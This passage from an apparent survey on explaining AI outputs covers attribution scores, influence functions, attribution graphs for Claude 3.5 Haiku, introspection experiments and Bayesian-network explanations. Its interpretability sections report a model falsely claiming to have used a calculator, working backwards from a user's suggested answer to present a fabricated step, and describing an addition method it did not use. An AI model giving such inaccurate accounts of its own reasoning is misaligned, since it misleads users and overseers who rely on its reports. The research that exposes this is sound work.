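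Limited access to a model can also be a problem. In a 2023 study of ChatGPT, Huang and colleagues removed words from film reviews and used the confidence scores the model gave in its replies to measure the effect. They found these scores too coarse to show what a single word contributed. They added, reasonably, that a person couldn't say how much one word in a long sentence had mattered either.

### Heat maps for pictures

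In many image generators, each region of the picture has a query and each word of the prompt has a key. The network compares them using the attention formula from the section on reasons given after an answer, which yields a weight for each word at each region. Averaging a word's weights over the layers and the noise-removal steps produces a map of where the network attended to that word. For the prompt "a dog on a beach", the map for "dog" will often have high weights over the dog.

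Such a map lets the user quickly check whether the generator has attached "red" to the dog's collar or to the dog. It doesn't show that the word caused what appears there, because the network also passes information along other routes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dispute among language model researchers over whether attention explains what a network does. The user can test the map by swapping "dog" for "cat" and keeping the same seed.

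### Tracing an output to the training data

The causes of an output also include the texts the model learned from. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for long passages that also appear word for word in the output. It needs the full training data, which most companies keep private. A match shows only that the model could have learned the wording from that document. Medical phrases such as "no acute distress" occur in so many records that removing any one record from the training data would make no difference to the output.

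Influence functions address that question directly. They estimate how an output would change if a training example had counted for slightly more or less. For a training example z and an output quantity f, such as the log probability of "Yes", the influence is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. The last factor shows how changing each weight would affect the model's error L on the example, H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the trained weights, and the first factor shows how changing each weight would affect the output.

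The simplest example is a model with one weight that predicts the same blood pressure for everyone. If it is trained to minimize squared error on ten patients whose readings average 130, it will predict 130. One of the ten had a reading of 190. The influence function estimates that removing him from the training data would lower the prediction by 6, to 124. Retraining on the other nine gives 123.3, and the estimate would be closer with more patients.

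The formula is much harder to apply to a large language model. The number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has brought the error to its minimum, but training usually stops before then. Barez and colleagues describe several substitutes that need less computation, including some that retrain models on different parts of the data or follow the training as it happens.

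A traced document can be more useful to the doctor than a score. If the model's sentence about ST segments matches a passage in a cardiology textbook, she can read the passage and judge whether it applies to her patient. If it does, the textbook supports the diagnosis whether or not it influenced the model.

### Scores and arguments

Scores for the findings give her nothing like that to read. If an engineer got the +0.30 for a flat ST segment by changing the input and rerunning the model, the score is part of a causal explanation of the output. It doesn't mean that flat ST segments cause heart disease or even indicate it. As Sarpong and Commey warn, interpreting scores causally requires assumptions about how the data arose, and people rarely state them.

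A minimal sufficient reason looks more like an argument, because it can be written as a rule: if the patient is a man with a flat ST segment, then the output is 1. The rule always holds, but its conclusion is about the program's output, not the patient's heart. Suppose the program had learned to output 1 whenever the referral came on a cardiology clinic's letterhead. The letterhead would then be a minimal sufficient reason, and it would probably get the top attribution score as well. Both explanations would be faithful to the program, and they would give the doctor good reason to ignore its diagnosis.

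## Reading the computation inside the network

Researchers might learn from an attribution score that the clinic's letterhead mattered, but not what the model did with it. The letterhead could have directly raised the probability of "heart disease", or it could have made the model give more weight to the flat ST segment. To find out which, researchers have to follow the computation from the prompt to the answer, which they call mechanistic interpretability.

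### From neurons to attribution graphs

Anyone who has a copy of a model can read every number it computes, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. A single neuron, one of the network's basic units, usually responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they represent each concept with a combination of many neurons.

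Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, got around this by training a second, more readable network to reproduce what the neurons do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The second network has 30 million units, very few of which are active at once. Researchers call these units features, the same word they use for parts of the input, but here it means patterns of activity inside the network. Many of the units each respond to one recognizable thing, and the researchers label them by reading texts that activate them.

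For each prompt, they note which features are active and calculate how much each one contributes to the later ones. They keep Haiku's attention weights for that prompt fixed, so the contributions simply add up:

input to feature t = Σ_s a_s · w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activity of an earlier feature s, and w_{s→t} is the strength of its connection to t. Feature t becomes active if its input exceeds a threshold.

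In an invented example, a "flat ST segment" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a "reduced blood flow" feature. A "normal blood pressure" feature has an activity of 1.5 and a connection of −0.2 to the same feature. The total input to "reduced blood flow" is (2 × 0.6) + (1.5 × −0.2) = 0.9. If the threshold is 0.5, "reduced blood flow" becomes active and may raise the logit of "Yes".

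Wherever the substitute doesn't match Haiku, the researchers add an error node to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they show roughly how much the substitute misses. The researchers then remove whatever contributes little to the output and group features with similar meanings. The resulting diagram is called an attribution graph. A circuit is a set of connected features that does a particular job.

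### Replacing Texas with California

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized this answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital. The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to favour "Austin", but "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin".

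The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed the activity inside Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

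This is the same kind of test as changing the patient's ST segment, but it changes an intermediate step instead of the prompt. It is strong evidence because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced Sacramento. Some of the other agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence, because the researchers hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some internal effects will match the graph. They therefore rely mostly on changes in Haiku's output.

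### How Claude added 36 and 59

Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing down any working. Lindsey and colleagues found that it does so by two routes at once.

One route estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Haiku answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. To identify what each feature did, the researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated the feature.

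The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and Haiku also uses it in text that isn't about arithmetic. In one text, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it could get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

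They also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced how Haiku had produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, not the schoolbook method it had described.

Haiku's reply is a good justification, because anyone who follows the steps will see that the sum is 95, but it is false as a causal explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model learns to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learns to do sums through training that adjusts its weights until the answers come out right. Nothing in that process makes the model's explanation match the method it uses.

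Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring, and add by a method resembling clock arithmetic. For example, on a dial with ten positions 36 degrees apart, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. This could be compatible with Haiku's two routes, since the distance along a helix could give a number's rough size and the position around it could give the last digit.

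### A square root, a guess and a borrowed answer

Lindsey and colleagues also compared Haiku's written reasoning with its internal activity on three problems. One required the square root of 0.64. Haiku's chain of thought on this problem was faithful, since the graph showed that it had reached its answer through the square root of 64, as it had written.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot compute without a tool. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The graph contained no sign of any calculation, so Haiku was apparently guessing. The researchers acknowledge that their method could have missed something, such as a bias towards certain digits.

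In the remaining case, Haiku had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. The graph showed that Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76, so a reader who checked the step might have attributed the difference to rounding.

When the researchers then varied the suggested answer, Haiku's steps in the cosine problem led to whatever number the user had suggested, but in the square root problem Haiku still found that the root of 64 was 8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" also moved Haiku away from 0.8.

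The hint experiments with multiple-choice questions could show that a hint had changed an answer. The graph also traces how the hint entered the calculation, but it doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint, because the method takes the attention weights as given. An auditor examining an unfamiliar answer would also lack the researchers' advantage of knowing what to look for.

### How much a graph leaves out

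These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of Haiku's computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that understanding a single graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words, whereas a chain of thought can run to thousands.

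The features may also depend on the tool used to extract them. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues list instability as a known problem with sparse autoencoders, a related way of extracting features. Retraining one from a different random seed can produce different features, so two teams could describe the same network in different terms, much as two runs of SHAP gave Alice different reasons for her rejection.

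Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at reasoning without writing it down. Another is that models have misbehaved, in some cases by attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved hard to obtain. Tools that describe internal activity in words have done better, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

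Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Because two leading teams are turning to other work, the doctor is unlikely to get a complete trace of her "Yes" any time soon.

The doctor's patient might get something more modest from Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at a given layer. It relies on Jacobians, which are tables of how a small change in each internal number would affect later ones, and averages them over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report preliminary evidence in *Circuits Updates* that discarding the noisiest of these tables makes the lens more reliable at finding the intermediate concepts a model reasons with. In the patient's case, the lens might bring up "reduced blood flow" halfway through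 the network. Someone would still have to suppress that concept to find out whether it affected the answer.

### Training a model to describe activations

A language model could also learn to put internal activity into words. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first published in November 2025, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

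- What does an internal feature respond to? If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- What would happen if internal activity changed? The researchers ran "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change, and to what.
- Which parts of the input matter? The explainer had to predict whether removing a hint, for example, would change the answer.

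The researchers took the correct answers from existing interpretability tools and experiments on the target model. They wanted to know whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outsider lacks. If it does, a model trained to explain itself should do better than other models trained to explain it.

The main target model was Llama-3.1-8B. In the table, the new-features column gives a judge model's rating of the descriptions, out of 100. The whole-activations column covers a harder task that the explainers were not trained on. It shows how well a description predicted when the pattern would be active, as a correlation multiplied by 100.

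| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target model) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access, and they found the same pattern for the other two kinds of question. The target beat Qwen, and it beat the much larger Llama on whole activations. But Llama-3-8B, a different model, did just as well as the target. The advantage seems to come from having internal patterns similar to the target's, which another model can also have. The large Llama's rating for new features rose from 63.9 to 74.1 after the researchers fitted a translation between its activations and the target's.

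A model explaining itself did about as well with 0.8 per cent of the training data as the copying method did with all of it.

This set-up is quite different from a model reporting on its own thinking. The researchers gave the explainer the pattern as part of its input, and the target was a copy of the same model, kept fixed while the explainer trained. Some of the explainer's training answers came from automated descriptions of features, so it may have learned their mistakes. Such a tool could still be useful to the doctor, who can't interpret an internal pattern just by rerunning the model.

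### Planting a thought

To find out whether a model can report its own state as it runs, one has to know what that state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this by planting one, the method that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used with Qwen. He recorded a model's activity on a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a vector v that represented dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and changed its activity at one layer:

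h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activity and α sets the strength.

To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before its text mentioned the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so its reports were not simply the result of a general bias towards saying yes.

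The model failed more often than it succeeded. It often failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones could make it babble about the concept. After one injection of "ocean", the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean was calm.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the doctor's question. He put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before that point, it answered that it had meant to say the word. So the model's account of what it had meant depended on its earlier internal activity. The account it gave after the injection was wrong, since the model had not chosen the word.

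Later work suggests that the ability to detect injections depends heavily on training. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that models detected injections across varied prompts without false alarms, and that this ability came largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model (7 billion weights) that learned to detect injections and could name "volcano", a concept absent from its training.

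Singh and colleagues argue that such results fall short of introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires a report to depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain. The report must also come from a second-order representation, meaning one that represents the model's own state and not just the world. They point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high, and it would often be right without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

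They used the condition about inputs to re-examine other studies, in which models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. In one study, the labels recorded how strongly a model's activity favoured a fact it had learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted that fact. Gemma 3 27B chose the right one of three labels 48 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that received only the initial codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57 per cent of the time, so the task provided no evidence that Gemma was consulting its own states. In another study, the researchers scrambled the data so that the labels no longer matched anything meaningful in the text, and the models were little more accurate than if they had always given the most common label.

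Lindsey's experiment passes that test, since the injection appears nowhere in the prompt. To find out whether models were only noticing that something was odd, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and "neither", Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

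The researchers could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because outsiders cannot alter those models' activations. They also acknowledge that their results don't prove that models lack introspection. The bread experiment is harder to explain as a general sense of oddness, because the injection made the model treat an odd word as normal. But the model could have done this by comparing the word with its earlier activity, without representing any intention.

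A report can be faithful without the strong kind of introspection, so the doctor doesn't need that. But the report must be specific, and there is little evidence that models' reports are. A model that can sometimes detect that its state is unusual may still be unable to identify which finding led to "Yes".

### Causes that may not be reasons

A complete and faithful graph of the doctor's "Yes" would answer her causal question. Whether it gave her a reason to believe the diagnosis would depend on what the features were.

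In one of Lindsey and colleagues' medical cases, the features behind Haiku's answer represented things a doctor would mention. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. Told to pick one further symptom to ask about, Haiku chose visual disturbances. Features for pregnancy, and to a lesser extent for high blood pressure, had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not named in the prompt. Those features activated others for its symptoms, including visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku's top suggestion became loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis represented in its computation.

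The researchers stress that this was a textbook case. In a less clear case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good question. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, contributed to this suggestion, but none of his listed symptoms did much to activate them. The researchers could not tell whether Haiku was comparing that diagnosis with heart failure. A doctor who read this graph would learn that the features helped produce the question, but not why they were active.

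The addition circuit falls in between. People don't learn at school to combine "near 92" with "ends in 5", but these steps can support the answer. If the true sum is within 4 of the estimate, it lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. The missing premise is that the estimate is always that close, which someone could check by running all 10,000 sums. So a circuit with unfamiliar steps can still be a rational explanation if people can work out what each step means and confirm that it is reliable.

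If they can't, the graph explains only how the model works. The doctor might still have good reason to trust a model whose features nobody understood, for instance if it had correctly diagnosed a thousand similar patients, but that reason would come from the model's record.

The connection strengths in the pre-eclampsia graph describe how heavily Haiku weighted pregnancy and blood pressure. They don't show whether a doctor should weight these findings the same way, which depends on how often women with them turn out to have the condition.

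## Bayesian networks: explanation by calculated belief

A Bayesian network stores facts such as how common a disease is and how often people who have it show a particular finding. Software uses these facts to calculate how likely a patient with that finding is to have the disease. A doctor can read and question every number used in the calculation.

### A graph and its tables

A Bayesian network consists of a graph and a table for each variable. Each variable is a point in the graph. Arrows run from some variables to others, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Its table lists the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

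*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín) reproduces a textbook example with five variables. Air pollution and smoking are the parents of lung cancer, which is the parent of both an abnormal X-ray and breathlessness. The table for lung cancer gives smokers a probability of 0.05 in heavy pollution and 0.03 in light pollution. For non-smokers, the figures are 0.02 and 0.001.

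To get the probability of a complete description of a patient, the software multiplies one entry from each table:

P(X_1, …, X_n) = Π_i P(X_i | parents of X_i)

For example, the probability that someone lives with low pollution, smokes, has lung cancer, has an abnormal X-ray and is breathless is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.03 × 0.90 × 0.65, or about 0.005. One can calculate other probabilities by adding up such products. An abnormal X-ray, for example, raises the probability of lung cancer from 1.2 to 5.0 per cent. The five variables have 32 possible combinations, but the tables need only ten numbers, because the graph has no direct link between some variables, such as smoking and the X-ray.

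The same tables can generate imaginary patients. The software draws the pollution level and the smoking habit at random, then draws whether the patient has lung cancer from the row that matches them, and so on down the arrows. *How long, O Bayesian network, will I sample thee?* (2018) translates Bayesian networks into small programs to work out how long sampling them takes. So a Bayesian network is a stochastic generative model, like a language model. A language model similarly multiplies conditional probabilities, one for each token, but each depends on all the text before it through billions of unlabelled weights. In a Bayesian network, the variables have names, and the arrows and tables specify how they depend on each other.

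A doctor using a Bayesian network usually wants the probability rather than a random draw, so she doesn't have to ask why the software drew one answer and not another.

### The burglar and the earthquake

Suppose that on any night the probability of a burglary at a house is 0.01, the probability of an earthquake is 0.02, and the two events are independent. The alarm sounds exactly when at least one of them happens. The owner is away and gets an alert on her phone that the alarm is sounding.

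P(alarm) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298

P(burglary | alarm) = 0.01 / 0.0298 ≈ 0.34

Then she hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, and the probability of a burglary drops back to 0.01. Researchers call this explaining away. The earthquake would have set off the alarm whether or not anyone had broken in, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary.

The drop can seem strange because earthquakes have nothing to do with burglars, but the owner can check it by imagining 10,000 nights. About 100 of them have a burglary, 200 have an earthquake and 2 have both, so the alarm sounds on 298. There is a burglary on 100 of those 298 nights, or 34 per cent, but on only 2 of the 200 nights with an earthquake, or 1 per cent.

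Ignoring the news would cost her money. If she heard it and still believed the chance of a burglary was 34 per cent, she would pay 30 pence for a ticket worth £1 if there had been a burglary. On nights like this one, she would lose an average of 29 pence per ticket.

Her count is the same arithmetic as the software's calculation, so it explains why the software gave 0.34 and, if the numbers in the tables are right, why she should believe it. She can challenge those numbers one by one. If looters come out after earthquakes and burgle 5 per cent of houses like hers, the answer after the news should be 0.05. If an earthquake sets off the alarm only half the time, it should be 0.02.

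### The best explanation of the evidence

The owner might instead ask why the alarm sounded. Researchers have proposed several formal ways to choose the best answer. The most probable explanation is the set of values for all the unobserved variables with the highest probability given the evidence. A maximum a posteriori (MAP) assignment does the same for only a chosen group of those variables.

Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, propose a different standard. Their most relevant explanation can include as few or as many of the chosen variables as it needs, and it is the one with the highest generalized Bayes factor:

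GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

Here e is the evidence and x is the proposed explanation. The factor shows how many times the evidence multiplies the odds of x. A factor below 1 means that the evidence counts against x. These are the figures for the alarm:

| Proposed explanation | Probability given the alarm | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 67% | 100 |
| Earthquake and no burglary | 66% | 98 |
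| No burglary | 66% | 0.02 |
| Burglary | 34% | 50 |
| Earthquake and burglary | 0.7% | 34 |

The most probable explanation has to give a value to both variables, so it is an earthquake and no burglary. The most relevant explanation is just an earthquake. If the owner asks for a MAP assignment for burglary alone, she gets "no burglary", which is probably true but is a ridiculous explanation of an alarm.

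In larger networks, the most probable explanation includes more irrelevant details. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (Derks and de Waal, 2021) shows this with the Asia network, a standard teaching example about lung disease. For a breathless patient, the most probable explanation includes smoking and bronchitis, but it also specifies whether he has been to Asia and what his X-ray would show. The most relevant explanation is bronchitis alone, with a Bayes factor of 6.1, compared with 2.0 for the runner-up.

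MAP can also give a different explanation when someone describes the same situation in more detail. Yuan and colleagues discuss a Mr Smith, who is healthy with a probability of 0.8. He probably spends his holiday hiking if he is healthy and at home if he is ill. He survives the holiday. The MAP explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking, which has a joint probability with his survival of 0.71. Now suppose the network lists 100 hiking trails separately, all equally likely. Each trail gets a hundredth of the 0.71, so the MAP explanation becomes that he was ill and stayed at home, at 0.14.

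The Bayes factor can rank an unlikely explanation first, because it measures how much the evidence favours an explanation, not how likely the explanation is. In an invented example, one person in ten has a cold, and half of the people with colds cough, as do a fifth of everyone else. A rare disease affects one person in 100,000 and always causes a cough. For someone with a cough, the cold has a Bayes factor of 2.5 and the rare disease 4.3. The rare disease is therefore the most relevant explanation, although the person has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of having it.

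### What people choose

Researchers used to defend these definitions by appealing to their own intuitions, which conflicted. In *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, Pacer, Williams and colleagues tested the definitions against other people's judgments. They recruited 188 people online and analysed the answers of the 109 who followed the instructions and passed the reading checks. Each participant learned how often certain things happened in a fictional world and what caused what, then wrote the single best explanation of an event.

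In one story, an alien had a disease. A certain gene made the disease more likely, and a vaccine made it slightly less likely, but aliens with the gene usually got the vaccine. Of the participants given this story or an equivalent one about lakes, 73 per cent chose the explanation that combined the risk factor with the lack of protection, which in the alien story meant the gene and no vaccine. By the researchers' figures, that explanation has a probability of only 19 per cent, while the most probable one, that the alien had the gene and had received the vaccine, has a probability of 50 per cent. People evidently prefer to cite things that made the event more likely.

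In another story, a fever required two proteins. Disease A produced both, disease B produced one, and diseases C and D each produced the other. Of the participants, 43 per cent chose B with C and 40 per cent chose A alone, although A alone is simpler and slightly more probable.

In the vaccine story, the most relevant explanation method matched people's choices fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.32 for most probable explanation. A method that scores causes by how much setting them would change the outcome did better, at 0.93. In the fever story, all the correlations were weak, between −0.06 and 0.22. When another 165 people rated ready-made explanations, the same two methods again did best.

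These results show which explanations people find plausible, but people can like an explanation that is wrong. Someone who had to guess the alien's vaccination record should go with the probabilities.

### Turning the calculation into arguments

None of these methods shows the doctor how an X-ray result affected the probability of lung cancer. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that traces the routes through the network from each piece of evidence to the conclusion. It calculates how much each route shifts the odds, ranks the routes by strength and turns the strongest into text.

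Suppose a patient in the Asia network has an abnormal X-ray but no tuberculosis. According to the text, the X-ray makes it much more likely that he has tuberculosis or lung cancer. Since he doesn't have tuberculosis, lung cancer becomes much more likely.

The method also has to decide when to present two routes as one argument. For example, suppose a lamp lights only if two fair coins both land heads. The odds of it lighting start at 1 to 3, and learning that one coin landed heads triples them. Learning that both did makes the lamp certain to light, but treating the coins as separate arguments would only triple the odds twice, to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. The text has to present the coins together because their separate effects don't multiply to give the joint effect.

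Such text only approximates the calculation. Sevilla and colleagues put 200 random questions to each of seven networks with between 5 and 37 variables. The probabilities implied by the arguments differed from the standard calculation by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, although the two ranked the cases very similarly. The arguments tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. The wording is also coarse. "Strongly" covers changes of 1 to 10 in the log odds, so with natural logarithms it could mean that the odds tripled or rose 20,000-fold. A doctor who reads the text instead of the tables has to ask again how faithful it is to the calculation.

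She may care less about the route from evidence to conclusion than about whether another test would change her mind. Derks and de Waal recommend the same-decision probability, the chance that she would make the same decision after learning some facts she doesn't yet know. Suppose the owner of the house calls the police whenever the probability of a burglary exceeds 20 per cent. With the alarm sounding, it is 34 per cent, so she would call. But there is a 67 per cent chance that the radio would report an earthquake and she would decide not to call. Her same-decision probability is only 33 per cent, so she should turn on the radio first.

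A good explanation also depends on what the listener already believes. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot that takes a long route because the short corridor is probably crowded. If its supervisor thinks the corridor is clear, the explanation has to address that belief. The paper's method uses probabilistic logic to search for statements that make the robot's conclusion more probable while conflicting as little as possible with the supervisor's beliefs.

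### Trying the explanations on people

Sevilla and colleagues tested their text on 25 computer scientists and engineers from their professional network, and excluded four who had misunderstood or rushed the task. The participants compared the text with a plain statement of how the probability had changed and with an older method that sorts the evidence into supporting and opposing items. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the new text 4.10 for helping them understand the change, against 3.24 for the plain statement and 3.15 for the older method. The new text was not significantly easier to follow than the plain statement.

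Babakov and colleagues then tried the method with 124 members of the general public, recruited online. All had at least some college education, and most had little experience of Bayesian networks. They read an introduction, watched a video and took a five-question quiz. Half got every answer right, but only 65 per cent could identify an example of a variable.

Each participant then saw one of two car accidents. In one, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 per cent. Participants rated this prediction, then saw an explanation and rated that. According to the explanation, the brakes suggested a mild accident and the medical costs a severe one, and the costs were slightly stronger evidence.

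The researchers analysed the answers of 88 people, after removing careless or very fast participants and 25 who scored below 4 on the quiz. Most found the prediction alone clear and reasonably justified but still wanted an explanation. Once they had one, most agreed that it was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but their study design can't establish this. Participants rated different statements before and after the explanation, and no one saw the prediction a second time without an explanation. The researchers also didn't test whether participants could then predict the network's answers or spot a mistake, which matters because an explanation does harm if it increases trust in a bad network.

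In their comments, many participants wanted to know how much each fact had counted, and some asked where the initial probabilities came from. Others noticed that the text described a weak effect while the diagram showed a large jump. The text covered one route at a time, whereas the diagram showed the combined effect of all the evidence.

*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language* (Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter, 2020) describes a small trial in which clinicians read explanations from a network that predicts a blood-clotting disorder. The clinicians found the explanations clear and similar to their own reasoning, but their overall opinions were mixed, and the trial did not show that the explanations increased their trust.

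Hennessy and colleagues also explain why the graphs confuse people. Evidence can flow against the arrows, as when an X-ray result changes the probability of cancer. Two unrelated variables can also become related once someone observes their common effect, which is what the owner of the house needs to understand about the earthquake. Babakov and colleagues left this second kind of reasoning out of their introduction because they thought it might be too hard for the public.

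### Who supplies the numbers

The doctor's patient had a flat ST segment. Suppose that, in a network's tables, 20 per cent of men like him have heart disease, and a flat ST segment appears in 65 per cent of those with the disease and 30 per cent of those without it (all figures here are invented). The probability that he has heart disease is then 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.24), or 35 per cent. If only 10 per cent of the men at her clinic have the disease, that probability should be 19 per cent. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so to judge the result she needs to know where the 20 per cent came from.

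Experts can supply a network's structure and probabilities, or software can estimate them from data. *BARD* (2020) presents a system that helps groups of people with little training build a network and automatically generates explanations. Language models can also propose networks. One method in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) reproduced the Asia network perfectly, but this famous example was very likely in the models' training data. On a car insurance network with 52 arrows, the method's proposals needed about 36 corrections on average, which was the best result among methods that used only a language model.

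*ANCHOR* (2026) has a language model supply the factors and probabilities for a Bayesian network, then calculates the answer with Bayesian inference. This leaves a record that an auditor can trace, but the paper warns that the language model's biases and invented structure may carry over into the network. The auditor could explain exactly how a table entry of 0.65 affected a diagnosis, but to explain why the entry is 0.65, she would still have to ask a language model for its reasons.

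Size is another limit. A variable with k yes-or-no parents needs a table with 2^k rows, so one with ten parents needs 1,024. When the variables are densely connected, exact probabilities can also take impractically long to calculate, and software then has to approximate them. Sevilla and colleagues recommend their own method only for networks of around 20 variables.

Parisi and Hart (2020), in *Bayesian Networks Are Not the Solution to Opening Machine Learning’s Black Box*, make several of these points. They wrote for Cycorp, the company that sells the symbolic system Cyc, and their paper ends by recommending it. Their best argument is that people tend to read an arrow as a cause, when it may only record that two things go together. For example, a woman in hospital is more likely than most to have a newborn baby, but neither caused the other, since giving birth led to both. An arrow can also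 reflect a definition, as between having a male sibling and having a brother, and the graph doesn't distinguish these cases.

This matters when someone wants to act on an explanation. A network with an arrow from lung cancer to smoking could give the same probabilities as one with an arrow from smoking to lung cancer, but only the second would correctly predict what happens if a patient gives up smoking.

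Two of Parisi and Hart's other claims are less convincing. They say the table for a variable in a small company's network could reach an astronomical size, but with 100 friends, 200 customers and 300 products as the possible values, it would have 100 × 200 × 300 entries, or 6 million. That is far too many to check by hand, though a computer could easily store them. Parisi and Hart also argue that Bayesian networks can't generally supply arguments against a conclusion, but the explanation of the car accident supplied one when it cited the anti-lock brakes.

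### Bayesian networks in court

Lawyers and forensic scientists use Bayesian networks to weigh evidence such as DNA traces. Keppens (2019), in *Explainable Bayesian Network Query Results via Natural Language Generation Systems*, writes that their value lies in drawing out the rational implications of what people know, which people struggle to do unaided. He acknowledges that their use is controversial, partly because good explanations of the results are hard to obtain. In R v Adams (1996), the English Court of Appeal objected to having jurors weigh evidence with a mathematical formula when their task is to apply common sense.

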